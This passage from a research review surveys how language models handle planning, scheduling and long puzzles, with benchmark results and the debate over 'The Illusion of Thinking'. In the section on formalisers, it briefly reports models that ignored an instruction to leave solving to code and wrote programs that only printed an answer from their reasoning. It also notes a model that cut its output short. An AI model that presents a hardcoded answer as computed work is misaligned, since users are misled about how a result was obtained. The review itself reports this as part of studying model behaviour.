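| Number of towers, two goal blocks in each | 50 | 5 | 13 | 10 |

Gemini solved more problems than LAMA in every row, but LAMA had only 60 seconds per problem here, against 30 minutes in the study by Corrêa and colleagues. The problems with one goal block per tower also suit a model that works through one thing at a time, because it can clear each tower separately and never has to weigh one choice against another. With two goal blocks per tower, the best plan has to coordinate the towers, and most of Gemini's valid plans were then around 25% to 35% longer than necessary. The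 model used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the shortest plan for every type of problem. This constant rate is consistent with a model that simulates the moves one after another, and it may explain why the model fails the longest problems outright, since it would run out of tokens.

Extra constraints also force a planner to consider how choices interact. *LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) generates such constraints automatically. In one example, an agent in a grid of rooms has to reach a red ball, which takes four actions. Three constraints are then added: a green door must stay locked, the agent must visit a certain room at some point, and a purple box must later be in another room. These don't change how the agent can move, but they rule out the obvious route, and the shortest plan now has 14 actions.

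Researchers asked models for the shortest plan on Blocksworld problems with increasing numbers of constraints. OpenAI's o3 succeeded on 76% of the problems with 1 constraint, 30% with 3, 26% with 5, 10% with 7 and none with 10. GPT-5 and the other reasoning-trained models of 2025 also got worse as constraints were added. Typical errors included taking actions with unmet preconditions, mistaking doors for empty squares and overlooking constraints. The decline isn't due only to the number of constraints, because each one also tends to lengthen the shortest plan. The results predate Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, so they probably understate what current models can do.

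### Problems with no solution

A longer-lasting weakness is failing to recognise that a problem can't be solved. In the 2024 test, o1-preview identified 27% of 100 impossible Blocksworld problems as unsolvable and wrote a full plan for 54%. Two years later, the agents that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested still recognised unsolvable problems in under 10% of attempts. The two tests used different problems, so the figures don't show a decline, but they don't suggest much progress either.

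A planner needs only one path to the goal to solve a problem, but must rule out every path to show that no plan exists. A validator checks a plan by running it, so it can't confirm that there is none. Someone training a model would have to know beforehand that the problem was impossible, or run a planner to search it exhaustively.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, found a similar split in open models of up to 27 billion parameters. They used 1,040 questions on eight planning skills and fitted statistical models of the kind that exam designers use to separate ability from difficulty. The best balance of fit and simplicity came from a model with two separate abilities:

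P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the language model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty on each, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Because the two terms multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the first term is 90% and the second is 20%, the model answers correctly 18% of the time.

Larger models and longer reasoning improved performance on single steps, such as working out which actions are possible now and what state follows. They hardly improved reasoning about the whole space of possibilities, such as whether a fact can ever become true or which facts must be true at some point in every plan. Software that made the model keep files of visited states and dead ends didn't help much with this either. Huang and colleagues didn't test the largest commercial models, which may behave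 differently.

### Letting the model use a planner

Models can also avoid planning by translating a problem into PDDL and handing it to a classical planner. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this and repairs its PDDL up to four times using error messages from the planner and validator. In the current version of the paper, GPT-5.4 solved between 7% and 49% of the problems in four PlanBench domains on its own, and between 90% and 100% with the system. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% on its own and did not improve with the system. On Sokoban problems with long corridors, its score fell from 76% on its own to 68% with the system.

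The results for GPT-5.4 look low beside those of the older GPT-5, perhaps because of the settings. The scores are also somewhat uncertain because a smaller language model, GPT-5-mini, judged the answers, and its repeated judgments of the same answers differed by up to 12 percentage points. The system made little difference to either model on calendar and trip-planning problems, which are closer to timetabling than to finding a long sequence of actions.

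Classical planners still need far less computing power than language models when someone has already written the PDDL. They run on one processor core and often finish in seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. A language model is most useful when the problem is stated in ordinary language, or when it can do some work once and a planner can reuse the result.

*LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa et al., 2026) takes the second approach. GPT-5.6 Sol writes a heuristic for each domain, a program that estimates how many steps remain to the goal from any state. The search algorithm A\* then explores first the states with the lowest sum of steps taken and estimated steps remaining. If the estimate is never too high, any plan A\* returns is guaranteed to be the shortest.

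For the lift domain Miconic, GPT-5.6 Sol came up with this estimate:

steps remaining ≥ 2 × (passengers waiting) + (passengers aboard) + (other floors the lift must visit)

A waiting passenger has to board and leave, while a passenger aboard only has to leave. Suppose the lift is on floor 1 with one passenger aboard, another is waiting on floor 2, and both are going to floor 3. The estimate is 2 + 1 + 2 = 5, which is exactly the number of actions needed. The lift goes to floor 2, the waiting passenger boards, the lift goes to floor 3, and each passenger leaves in a separate action.

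Testing a heuristic on examples can't show that it never overestimates, so GPT-5.6 Sol also had to write a proof in Lean. The proof shows that the estimate is zero at the goal and that no action lowers it by more than one, so the estimate can't exceed the number of actions left. Lean checks the proof against the same code that the planner runs.

LeanPlan found shortest plans for 281 of 900 competition problems, with five minutes for each, and Scorpion, a leading classical planner for this task, found them for 221. Much of the gain came from the Spanner domain, without which LeanPlan led by 209 to 191, and Scorpion did better in four of the ten domains. Developing a heuristic took about 70 minutes and cost $17 per domain on average, after which the planner needed no further calls to the model. LeanPlan also solved more problems than Scorpion, 67 to 51 out of 270, across three domains that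 were not public before the experiment, so GPT-5.6 Sol could not have learned those heuristics from published solutions. The model developed them by writing code and proofs, the two kinds of work in which reasoning-trained models are strongest.

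## Scheduling

In scheduling, unlike planning, the activities are known in advance, and the task is to decide when each one happens and which machine, room or person it uses. Language models can answer in text, write a program that searches for a schedule, or translate the problem for a solver, an existing program that finds the best solution allowed by a set of constraints. In tests from August 2026, the valid schedules that models obtained through a solver usually matched the best known. But even the best models failed to get a valid schedule for just under half of the problems, often because they stated the constraints wrongly. These tests did not include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, which probably do better.

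### Checking, finding and optimising

Suppose three jobs each have to pass through machine 1 and then machine 2. Job A needs 3 hours on machine 1 and 2 on machine 2, B needs 1 and 4, and C needs 2 and 1. Each machine handles one job at a time, and the goal is to finish everything as early as possible. Two of the six possible orders look like this:

| Order | Machine 1 (hours) | Machine 2 (hours) | Finish |
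|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C | B 0–1, A 1–4, C 4–6 | B 1–5, A 5–7, C 7–8 | 8 |
| C, A, B | C 0–2, A 2–5, B 5–6 | C 2–3, A 5–7, B 7–11 | 11 |

To check a schedule, a program only has to compare times. No job may start on machine 2 before it leaves machine 1, and no machine may work on two jobs at once. This takes nine comparisons for three jobs and 400 for twenty.

Any order gives a valid schedule here, but extra rules can make one harder to find. If A must be finished by hour 5, only the two orders that start with A are valid. If the deadline is hour 4, no valid schedule exists, since A takes 5 hours. A university timetable must satisfy many such rules, and finding any valid one can be difficult.

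Finding the best schedule also means showing that nothing beats it. Machine 2 has 2 + 4 + 1 = 7 hours of work and can't start before hour 1, because every job first spends at least an hour on machine 1. No schedule can therefore finish before hour 8, so B, A, C is optimal. For larger problems, a lower bound this simple is often earlier than the best achievable finishing time, so a solver splits the problem into cases and discards each case that can't beat the best schedule found so far.

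For two machines, the mathematician Selmer Johnson published a shortcut in 1954. The scheduler finds the shortest time among the remaining jobs. If that time is on machine 1, the job goes as early as possible, and if it is on machine 2, the job goes as late as possible. The scheduler repeats this until every job has a place. Here the shortest time is 1 hour, for B on machine 1 and C on machine 2, so B goes first, C goes last and A goes between them.

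No comparable shortcut is known for three machines. This problem is NP-hard, meaning that a method that solved every case quickly would also give fast methods for all problems whose solutions are easy to check. Trying every order soon becomes impractical as jobs are added. Three jobs can be ordered in 6 ways, but twenty can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10^18 ways, which would take 77 years to try at a billion a second.

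### What a training reward can measure

Suppose trainers used the three-job problem for reinforcement learning and rewarded any valid schedule. All eight attempts would probably earn a reward of 1, whether they finished at hour 8 or hour 11, so the model would learn nothing about speed. To reward only optimal schedules, the trainers would need a solver or a matching lower bound to establish that the optimum is 8. They could also give higher rewards for earlier finishes without knowing the optimum. If one attempt finished at hour 8 and another at hour 11, the update would favour the first because it beat their mean of 9.5. This would teach the model to beat its typical attempts, but it wouldn't show how far those attempts are from optimal.

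*ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn the quality of a solution into one more rule. Once a solver has found the optimum, the trainers can set a limit slightly above it, such as 1.15 times its value. In the three-job problem, that limit would be 9.2 hours, which three of the six orders meet. The researchers' software can generate hundreds of thousands of problems with proven answers, which could supply rewards for reinforcement learning. However, the benchmark excludes the hardest problems because it keeps only those for which the commercial solver Gurobi can prove the optimum within a time limit.

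### Answering in text

ConstraintBench tests whether models can produce good solutions without a solver. Six models each attempted 200 problems of ten types, with a large allowance for reasoning but no tools. A solution counted as optimal if it came within 0.1% of Gurobi's. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, gave valid solutions to 65% of the problems and optimal ones to 30.5%. Four of the ten types involve scheduling:

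| Type | Valid, average of six models | Valid, GPT-5.2-pro | Optimal, GPT-5.2-pro | Median gap, all valid schedules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job-shop scheduling | 77% | 95% | 70% | 1.3% |
| Staff shifts | 71% | 85% | 55% | 0.0% |
| Project planning | 8% | 5% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Crew assignment | 1% | 0% | 0% | 7.0% |

The gap is a schedule's extra time or cost compared with the optimum, so a schedule that finishes at hour 11 instead of 8 has a gap of 37.5%. The models did well on staff shifts and on job-shop scheduling, where each job passes through the machines in its own fixed order, and their valid schedules were often close to optimal. The project-planning gap is based on only ten valid schedules, and the crew-assignment gap on one.

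In project planning, most of the 1,412 rule violations were tasks scheduled for too short a time. Every model made this error on nearly every problem, so search seems less likely to be the cause. Tso and colleagues conclude that the models misunderstood how durations work. An unclear convention for finish dates could have the same effect. If a three-day task starts on day 1, one reader might record its finish as day 3 and another as day 4.

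Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *SCHEDBench*, tested 13 models on 1,132 much larger problems, which they took from public libraries used to compare scheduling methods and rewrote in ordinary language. GPT-5.5 produced valid schedules for 56%, Gemini 3 Flash for 30% and GPT-5.4 for 4%. The models had to give only the schedule, without showing their working or using tools, and ran at their default settings, so some may have done little hidden reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 solved none of the 262 job-shop problems in SCHEDBench, but produced valid schedules for 80% of those in ConstraintBench, where it could reason at length. The problems in the two tests also differ in size, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

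A model can follow the rules of a job-shop problem without any search, because running the jobs one at a time is always valid. In the three-job example, this would take 13 hours, a gap of 62.5%. GPT-5.5 gave valid schedules for 98% of the job-shop problems, but a valid schedule can still be poor. Across all problem types, its valid schedules had a median gap of 10.5% and a mean gap of 741%. Some extremely poor schedules raised the mean. Rosters, which the test scores by penalty points, probably account for much of this, since models whose valid answers were almost all rosters had mean gaps above 1,000%.

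On a matched set of 470 problems, GPT-5.5 gave valid schedules for 84% when the descriptions were plain, but 61.5% when they had themed names, varied phrasing and shuffled constraints. Shuffling the constraints alone changed how often five of the weaker models broke rules by more than random variation would explain.

### Writing code that searches

A model that can run Python can search for a schedule with a program instead of in text. In *R1-Code-Interpreter*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained open models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters to alternate between written reasoning and short programs, reading each program's output before continuing. They collected 144 reasoning and planning tasks whose answers can be graded by fixed rules, and used 107 for training and 37 for testing. One task, BoxLift, resembles scheduling because robots with different lifting capacities have to lift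 all the boxes in as few time steps as possible.

Reinforcement learning worked well on one task at a time but poorly on many. With 50 examples per task, it raised the average score by 27.4 points when the model trained on a single task and by 3.3 points when it trained on all 107. The researchers explain this with the variance of the rewards. If a model solves a problem with probability p and makes n attempts, the expected squared difference between a reward and the mean is

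p × (1 − p) × (1 − 1/n)

With five attempts, the expected variance in score is 0.2 for a problem that the model solves half the time and about 0.008 for one that it solves 1% of the time. The size of the update depends on this variance. It was small for many of the 107 tasks because the model scored below 10% on them, and often scored zero. Another part of the training objective, a penalty for moving away from the starting model, then dominated the updates.

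The researchers dealt with this by ordering the training problems. They sampled 20 answers to each problem and started with those the model got right about half the time, then added the others in stages. Across the three model sizes, this raised the average gain from reinforcement learning to 9.3 points, up from 3.4. The 14-billion-parameter model improved from 44.1% to 72.4% on the test tasks, slightly above the 70.9% that GPT-4o scored with its own code tool. More than half of that improvement came from supervised fine-tuning on 6,500 solutions by GPT-4o, which brought the model to 60.1% before reinforcement learning. Without the fine-tuning, reinforcement learning barely helped. Larger models might have less trouble with varied tasks, since they would start with fewer scores near zero.

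During reinforcement learning, the models also wrote more code to check their own answers. But a model with access to code may not rely on it. In one example from the paper, GPT-5 wrote a program that gave the right answer, then submitted the wrong answer from its written reasoning.

Heuristic programming contests test search code more directly. Entrants write a program that finds as good a solution as it can to a problem whose optimum is usually unknown. The organisers rank programs by their scores, so they don't need a solver. *ALE-Bench* (2025) tested models on past contests from the Japanese site AtCoder, using a performance scale similar to a chess rating. OpenAI's o4-mini, at high reasoning effort, ranged from 791 in one contest to 2,545 in another. In a third it scored 2,236, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 123. An agent built for these contests improved from 1,265 to 2,446 in one contest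 after two additions to the software around the model, but only from 1,075 to 1,189 in another. These results are for models from mid-2025, so they are poor evidence of what current ones can do.

### Stating the problem for a solver

*Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) compared text answers with solver code on 300 job-shop and project scheduling problems from SCHEDBench. The code called CP-SAT, a free solver from Google, and a separate checker compared every schedule with the original data.

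| Model | Text: valid | Text: median gap | Solver code: valid | Solver code: median gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.0% | 36.7% | 53.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.7% | 18.3% | 56.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 16.7% | 51.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.0% | 24.5% | 12.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.7% | 395.8% | 21.7% | 2.6% |

With solver code, the typical valid schedule from most models matched the best known result. GPT-5.5 produced no more valid schedules with a solver than without one, but their quality was much higher. The table probably overstates how much a solver helped Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, because they had so little room to reason in the text condition. The gaps in each column also cover different problems, because they are calculated only for valid schedules.

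Only 5% of GPT-5.5's programs failed to run. In about 42% of cases, the program ran but either returned a schedule that broke the original constraints or found no schedule. A solver can't detect that a constraint is missing or contains the wrong number, so it returns the best schedule for the constraints it was given.

Smaller models had trouble just writing working solver code. The researchers therefore designed SDDL, a small language with seven kinds of statement, such as one requiring task a to finish before task b starts. Another program translates these statements into solver code. With SDDL, Qwen3.5-27B produced valid schedules for 55.3% of the problems, up from 21.7%, and the share of runs that crashed fell from 62.7% to 16%. The remaining 29% or so ran without crashing but produced no valid schedule.

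The benefit of a solver depends heavily on the type of problem. In an additional SCHEDBench experiment, nine models wrote solver code for the matched set of 470 problems, in their fully varied wording. GPT-5.4 did best overall. These are the shares of valid schedules, with GPT-5.5's text answers for comparison:

| Type | Average number of constraints | GPT-5.4, text | GPT-5.4, solver code | GPT-5.5, text |
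|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job-shop | 696 | 0% | 100% | 98% |
| Projects, one way to do each activity | 322 | 0% | 13% | 20% |
| Projects, several ways | 740 | 1% | 42% | 53% |
| Nurse rosters, 25 nurses for a week | 30 | 0% | 0% | 91% |
| Nurse rosters, competition problems | 107 | 57% | 45% | 64% |
| University timetables | 157 | 0% | 0% | 5% |

The number of constraints doesn't explain these results. GPT-5.4's programs solved every job-shop problem, with nearly 700 constraints on average, but none of the one-week nurse rosters, with about 30. Job-shop problems repeat the same two rules many times, and models have probably seen a lot of code for them because they are a textbook example. The rosters combine exact staffing targets, limits on consecutive working days and preference costs. GPT-5.5 solved most of the rosters in text, so the descriptions were clear enough for a strong model. None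 of the nine models wrote a program that produced a valid university timetable.

*A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on finding meeting times, planning trips, arranging visits to friends across a city and solving logic puzzles. Each model answered in text, wrote a Python program, or wrote code for Z3, a solver that finds values satisfying a set of logical constraints. Models did worse when they wrote a program than when they answered in text in 15 of 24 combinations of model and problem type. They also did better with Python than with Z3 in 15 of 24, although Z3 searches for the solution itself. This may be because models have seen much more Python than Z3 code.

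In programs that ran but gave no plan or a wrong one, most of the errors were wrongly stated constraints, such as treating a start time as an end time. For Qwen3, one of the models, the share was 95%. Letting a model revise its program up to five times fixed most crashes, but the solver gives no error message when a time is misread.

In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (November 2026), Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues examined what models do before they write such programs. They told three open reasoning-trained models to leave the solving to the program, and labelled 2,000 of the results with the help of another language model. In 85% of cases, the model tried out possible answers in its reasoning anyway. On problems about meeting friends, trying out answers took nearly three times as many tokens for the largest third of problems as for the smallest third, while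 the share of correct programs fell from 70% to 51%.

Most programs then computed the answer again, but 47 of the 1,791 that ran only printed an answer from the reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B wrote 40 of these, all on the meeting problems. In 19 of the 47, the reasoning had reached a wrong answer, so the program was wrong too. When the reasoning was wrong, programs that did their own search were right 32% of the time, but 37 out of 84 reached the same wrong answer as the reasoning. A model that misread a constraint would produce this pattern, because it would write the same mistake into its program. For the same reason, a model that writes its own checker may approve its own faulty schedule.

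To stop the duplicated work, the researchers replaced the times and other values in the problem with placeholders and gave the program the real values only when it ran. This removed 97% of the unnecessary solving without reducing accuracy, whereas warnings in the prompt removed only about a quarter.

Skill in code has moved much of the difficulty of scheduling from searching for a good schedule to stating the constraints correctly. Trainers who have the original data can train models to state them, because a checker can compare each schedule with the true constraints. An ordinary user usually has only a description in words, and some constraints aren't written down at all. In the calendar problems of *PEARL* (2026), an assistant has to resolve clashes between events by learning the user's preferences over many decisions. Current models made many errors, and the paper proposes reinforcement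 learning to improve them. A solver could help with such a calendar only after the model had worked out what the user wants.

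## Long puzzles and the limits of search

Schedules are often hard to describe correctly, whereas many classic puzzles have rules that fit in a few sentences but solutions that can take hundreds of moves. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a study by Apple researchers, reported that reasoning-trained models solved small versions of four such puzzles but failed almost completely beyond a certain size. The paper started a dispute over whether the models were reasoning at all.

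Later work suggests that much of the failure came from small errors adding up over long answers. Newer models get much further when software helps them catch those errors. The newest models tested on Apple's own puzzles are GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, so these tests don't show what GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 can do.

### Four puzzles of adjustable size

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a pile of disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The goal is to move the pile to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, a solver has to shift the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then shift the n − 1 disks back on top of it. The minimum number of moves M(n) is therefore

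M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1

The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution, but the rule for finding the next move stays the same.

The researchers chose puzzles like this because they could raise the size step by step without changing the rules:

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution | Size at which DeepSeek-R1 collapsed |
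|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg | 2^n − 1 moves | 9 disks (511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty cell | (n + 1)² − 1 moves | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat | Depends on n and the boat | 3 pairs (11 crossings) |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks | Depends on the arrangement | 30 blocks |

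In River Crossing, no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens and no tools. A simulator checked every move and accepted any valid solution, not only the shortest. On the smallest puzzles, models without reasoning training did at least as well as reasoning-trained ones. Reasoning-trained models led at middle sizes, and at large sizes the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Near that point the reasoning-trained models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help with Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that generalises beyond a certain complexity.

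### Which objections hold

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Claude Opus largely drafted, objected first that the models hit their token limit. Each Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens, so 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens, while 13 need about 82,000, which is over the limit. Failures at 13 disks or more therefore show nothing about reasoning, and the Apple researchers have since removed Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks from the test. But 8 disks need only about 2,600 tokens, and models already failed at that size.

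Lawsen suggests that models also cut their answers short, and quotes one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". This can explain unfinished lists of moves, but not early errors. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first error with 8 disks typically came around move 40 of 255. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also describes a Hanoi test with a 30,000-token limit in which no answer broke off, so length limits were not the main cause of failure there either.

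The objection about River Crossing is correct. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that n pairs can cross in a boat for k people only if k is at least 4 or n is at most 2k − 1. With a boat for three, the limit is five pairs. The Apple researchers had tested six or more pairs with that boat and counted every answer as a failure. They have now dropped those cases. The objection doesn't explain the failures with three pairs and a boat for two, which is solvable. A boat for four would have made the puzzle solvable for larger groups but far easier, because one pair could ferry the other pairs across one at a time without any actor leaving their agent.

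Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and others nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise success rate. The models clearly knew the method, but a Hanoi program is a textbook exercise, so this is weak evidence that they could write a program for an unfamiliar puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues respond that they wanted to measure step-by-step reasoning without tools, much as a teacher may ask students to integrate by hand although software can do it.

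Both sides are right about different abilities. Writing a program shows that a model understands the solution, and listing the moves shows how reliably it can carry it out. People also make mistakes in long lists of moves, but *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, rejects this as an excuse because a general AI ought to combine the strengths of people with the reliability of machines.

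### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, and the chance is the same for every move whatever happened before. It then gets a whole solution of T moves right with probability p^T. For Hanoi this gives:

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
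| 12 | 4,095 | Practically 0 | 2% | 66% |

A model's success rate can collapse on longer puzzles without any change in how the model works. If it gets each move right 99.9% of the time, its chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi without an error falls from 77% with 8 disks to 2% with 12.

The newer *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and four other models on nine puzzles, including Hanoi, River Crossing and Checker Jumping. Success again dropped sharply beyond a certain size, often by more than 50%. They argue that a model following a real algorithm would decline gradually, so a sudden drop suggests pattern matching. But their paper also gives the formula p^T for the chance of getting all T steps right when each step has probability p of being correct. This formula predicts a sudden drop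 even for a model that follows the right algorithm with a small, constant error rate.

The formula is still only a rough guide, because errors are not independent. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for the first moves of a ten-disk Hanoi puzzle. They shuffled the disk labels so that a memorised solution wouldn't work, and gave the models a simple rule for every move. Accuracy still collapsed as they asked for more moves, which suggests that the models had trouble carrying out the method rather than finding it.

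Across eight tasks of this kind, p^T fitted the results badly. Raju and Netrapalli propose that a model's attention mechanism, which picks out the relevant earlier tokens, is slightly off in a consistent way. The deviations add up as the text gets longer, and once they pass a threshold the model produces a wrong token. In a simple case, their formula becomes

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

where c is the length of the task and r is a noise rate. Suppose a model succeeds half the time at 100 moves. This formula then gives 94% at 50 moves and 16% at 200, while independent errors would give 71% and 25%. The accuracy stays high for longer and then drops faster. The full formula, which also has a second adjustable number, fitted nearly all the tasks, although it failed for ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

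Apple's results also suggest that random sampling does not explain all the errors. When the researchers made DeepSeek-R1 always pick its most probable token, it solved none of the 8-disk puzzles, compared with 18% under normal random sampling.

A model that corrects its own mistakes can do better than the independence assumption predicts. If it makes a mistake on 1% of moves but notices and repairs nine out of ten, its effective accuracy is 99.9%, and its chance of solving ten disks rises from 0.003% to 36%. If it repairs 99 out of 100, the chance is 90%. Software can also correct some errors by having the model choose each move three times and taking the majority choice. If errors are independent, this reduces a 1% error rate to about 0.03%, which gives a 74% chance with ten disks. But if the model gets one particular move right only 40% of the time, voting lowers that move's accuracy to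 35%.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found both situations in Apple's puzzles. They put the winning strategy in the prompt and made a new model call for each move, showing the model only the current position. In Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% at every step, low enough for voting to correct the errors. Meyerson and colleagues had already used a similar method in 2025 to solve a Hanoi puzzle requiring more than a million moves without an error.

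In Checker Jumping, most steps were nearly error-free, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few steps wrong more than half the time on large boards. In most of these errors, the model chose the right move but miscopied the board, adding or dropping a checker in a long row of identical ones. The error-prone steps differed between models, so the puzzle's positions alone don't explain the errors.

When repeated answers disagree, Pushkin and Abbé have the model predict the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, and the software takes a vote among the predictions. With this remedy, o4-mini went from solving no puzzles with 13 checkers of each colour to solving 76%. GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 16 of each colour (288 moves) and 80% with 17 (323 moves), whereas the models in Apple's test had collapsed at around four. Each solution with 17 of each colour took about 43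 million tokens. The prompt supplied the strategy, so these results show how far careful software can extend execution, not whether the model could find the strategy alone.

### Length, branching and dead ends

A long solution can be easy to find. Someone who knows the rule for the Tower of Hanoi can work out the one correct move at each step without searching. Other puzzles have short solutions but offer many choices, and some allow moves that make the goal unreachable. A single success rate does not distinguish between these difficulties.

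In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of solution length by reducing Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, to a corridor one square wide. The player starts at one end, the goal is at the other, and a single box stands between them, so the solution is to move in one direction the right number of times. They tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120B on corridors 5 to 100 squares long, and accuracy fell sharply once a solution needed more than about 25 to 30 moves. Unlike the models in Apple's study, these did not write less as the puzzles grew, and in long corridors they often repeated the same step in their reasoning until they ran out of tokens.

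Monti and colleagues describe this as a limit on planning ahead, but they also trace most errors to miscounting the squares. Miscounting is the better explanation, since a corridor requires no planning. They also had GPT-5-mini describe the corridor to a classical planner. Accuracy declined more slowly, but the model often gave the planner the wrong corridor length, so the planner correctly solved a different puzzle. Frontier models have written valid plans of several hundred steps in classical planning, so thirty moves is not a general ceiling.

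River Crossing takes fewer moves than Hanoi but offers more choices at each one. With three pairs and a boat for two, there are 6 + 15 = 21 possible first boatloads, of which 9 are safe. With five pairs and a boat for three, there are 175 possible boatloads. The three-pair puzzle is small for a program that records the positions it has visited, because six people and a boat can be on two banks in only 2^7 = 128 ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made an error in River Crossing by about the fourth crossing, while it could write around 100 correct Hanoi moves with ten disks. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that worked River Crossing examples are rare on the web. If so, the models had learned a method for Hanoi but had to search for a solution to River Crossing, and they searched badly.

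In Checker Jumping, a solver must also notice dead ends. A checker can slide forward into the empty cell or jump forward over one checker of the other colour, and it can never move back. With two of each colour, the board starts as RR_BB. Sliding the nearest red checker gives R_RBB. Sliding the other one as well gives _RRBB, where no checker can move. The solver then has to go back to R_RBB and have a blue checker jump instead.

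Models sometimes repeat the same reasoning without making progress. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of an 18-disk Hanoi puzzle in which the first disk must move once, the second once, the third twice, and so on along the Fibonacci sequence. If the first disk is the smallest, this is impossible. The smallest disk must move before any other can, and if it moves only once, it must go straight to the target peg, where no other disk may be placed on top of it. The model never reached that conclusion and kept repeating the same guess about what the problem meant, almost word for word.

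### Solving with a checker at hand

A checker that reports mistakes during the work can make up for some of this. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) tested 51 models on a selection of 300 grid puzzles of 20 types, including Sudoku. In direct mode, a model had to give all its moves in one answer. In agentic mode, it could make moves gradually, ask a program which rule the board broke and where, and start again.

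On the same 84 puzzles, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort solved 20% directly and 56% in agentic mode. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, which lets it reason at length before answering, solved 29% directly and only 33% in agentic mode. Without extended thinking, it solved almost nothing directly but 30% of a smaller set in agentic mode. For that model, making moves and checking them seems to have replaced much of the missing written reasoning.

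GPT-5.2's gain is harder to interpret. On the full set of 300 puzzles, 35% of its direct requests at the highest effort ended without an answer, all after more than an hour and probably because of a server time limit. Agentic mode splits the work into many shorter requests, so some of the improvement may come from avoiding that limit. Waugh also ran each test only once.

A program that counts broken rules after each move doesn't detect every dead end, because a board can obey all the rules so far and still have no solution. It could still be useful in training, because it can reward partial progress even when every attempt at a puzzle fails.

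The number of moves in the solution explained only 9% of the variation in how often models solved a puzzle. The compressibility of the list of moves, measured with a standard compression program, explained 39%. Models did better on puzzles whose solutions had repeated patterns, which compress well. Hanoi's solution is extremely regular, which helps explain how models could write around 100 correct moves there and yet fail River Crossing almost immediately.

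By July 2026, newer models could solve demanding puzzles when given tools to undo moves or start again. The software company Quesma tested them on Baba Is You, a game in which players change the rules by pushing words around. Its harness let a model try moves, see what had changed, undo them or restart the level. Quesma's *Baba Is Solved by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that both models solved the game. With the undo command, a model doesn't have to reconstruct earlier positions from memory, but it must still decide when to go back.

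### When the easy puzzles are the hard ones

A puzzle's size also matters less than how closely it resembles what a model has practised. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trained a small language model from scratch on the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid to put them in order. The training data contained no human language, only a million random starting boards and the solutions a "teacher" program produced for them.

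It then solved 99.9% of 3,000 new random boards, nearly always using exactly the teacher's moves. There are more than ten trillion possible boards, so it can't have memorised the answers. One solution took 88 moves. If that length is typical, the model got about 99.999% of its moves right, far above the accuracy at which long Hanoi solutions fail.

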